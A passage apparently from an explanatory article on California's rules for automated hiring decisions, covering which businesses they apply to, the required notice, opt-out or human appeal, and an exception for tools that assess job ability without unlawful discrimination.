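A company that hires in several states must also consider California, whose rules for automated decisions start on the same day. As Zweifel-Keegan explained on 20 November, they cover only businesses that meet one of three tests, such as having annual revenue of roughly $28 million or handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households. Before using a covered system, those businesses must give a much fuller notice than Colorado requires, explaining how the system works, what role a human plays and how a person can opt out. A large employer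 could probably write one notice for both states, if applicants saw it by the time the company collected their information.

California also requires a business to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. To rely on this exception, the warehouse company would want tests showing how well the tool identifies good workers in each group. Its vendor could use the same results to support its advertising if the FTC asked about the ads.
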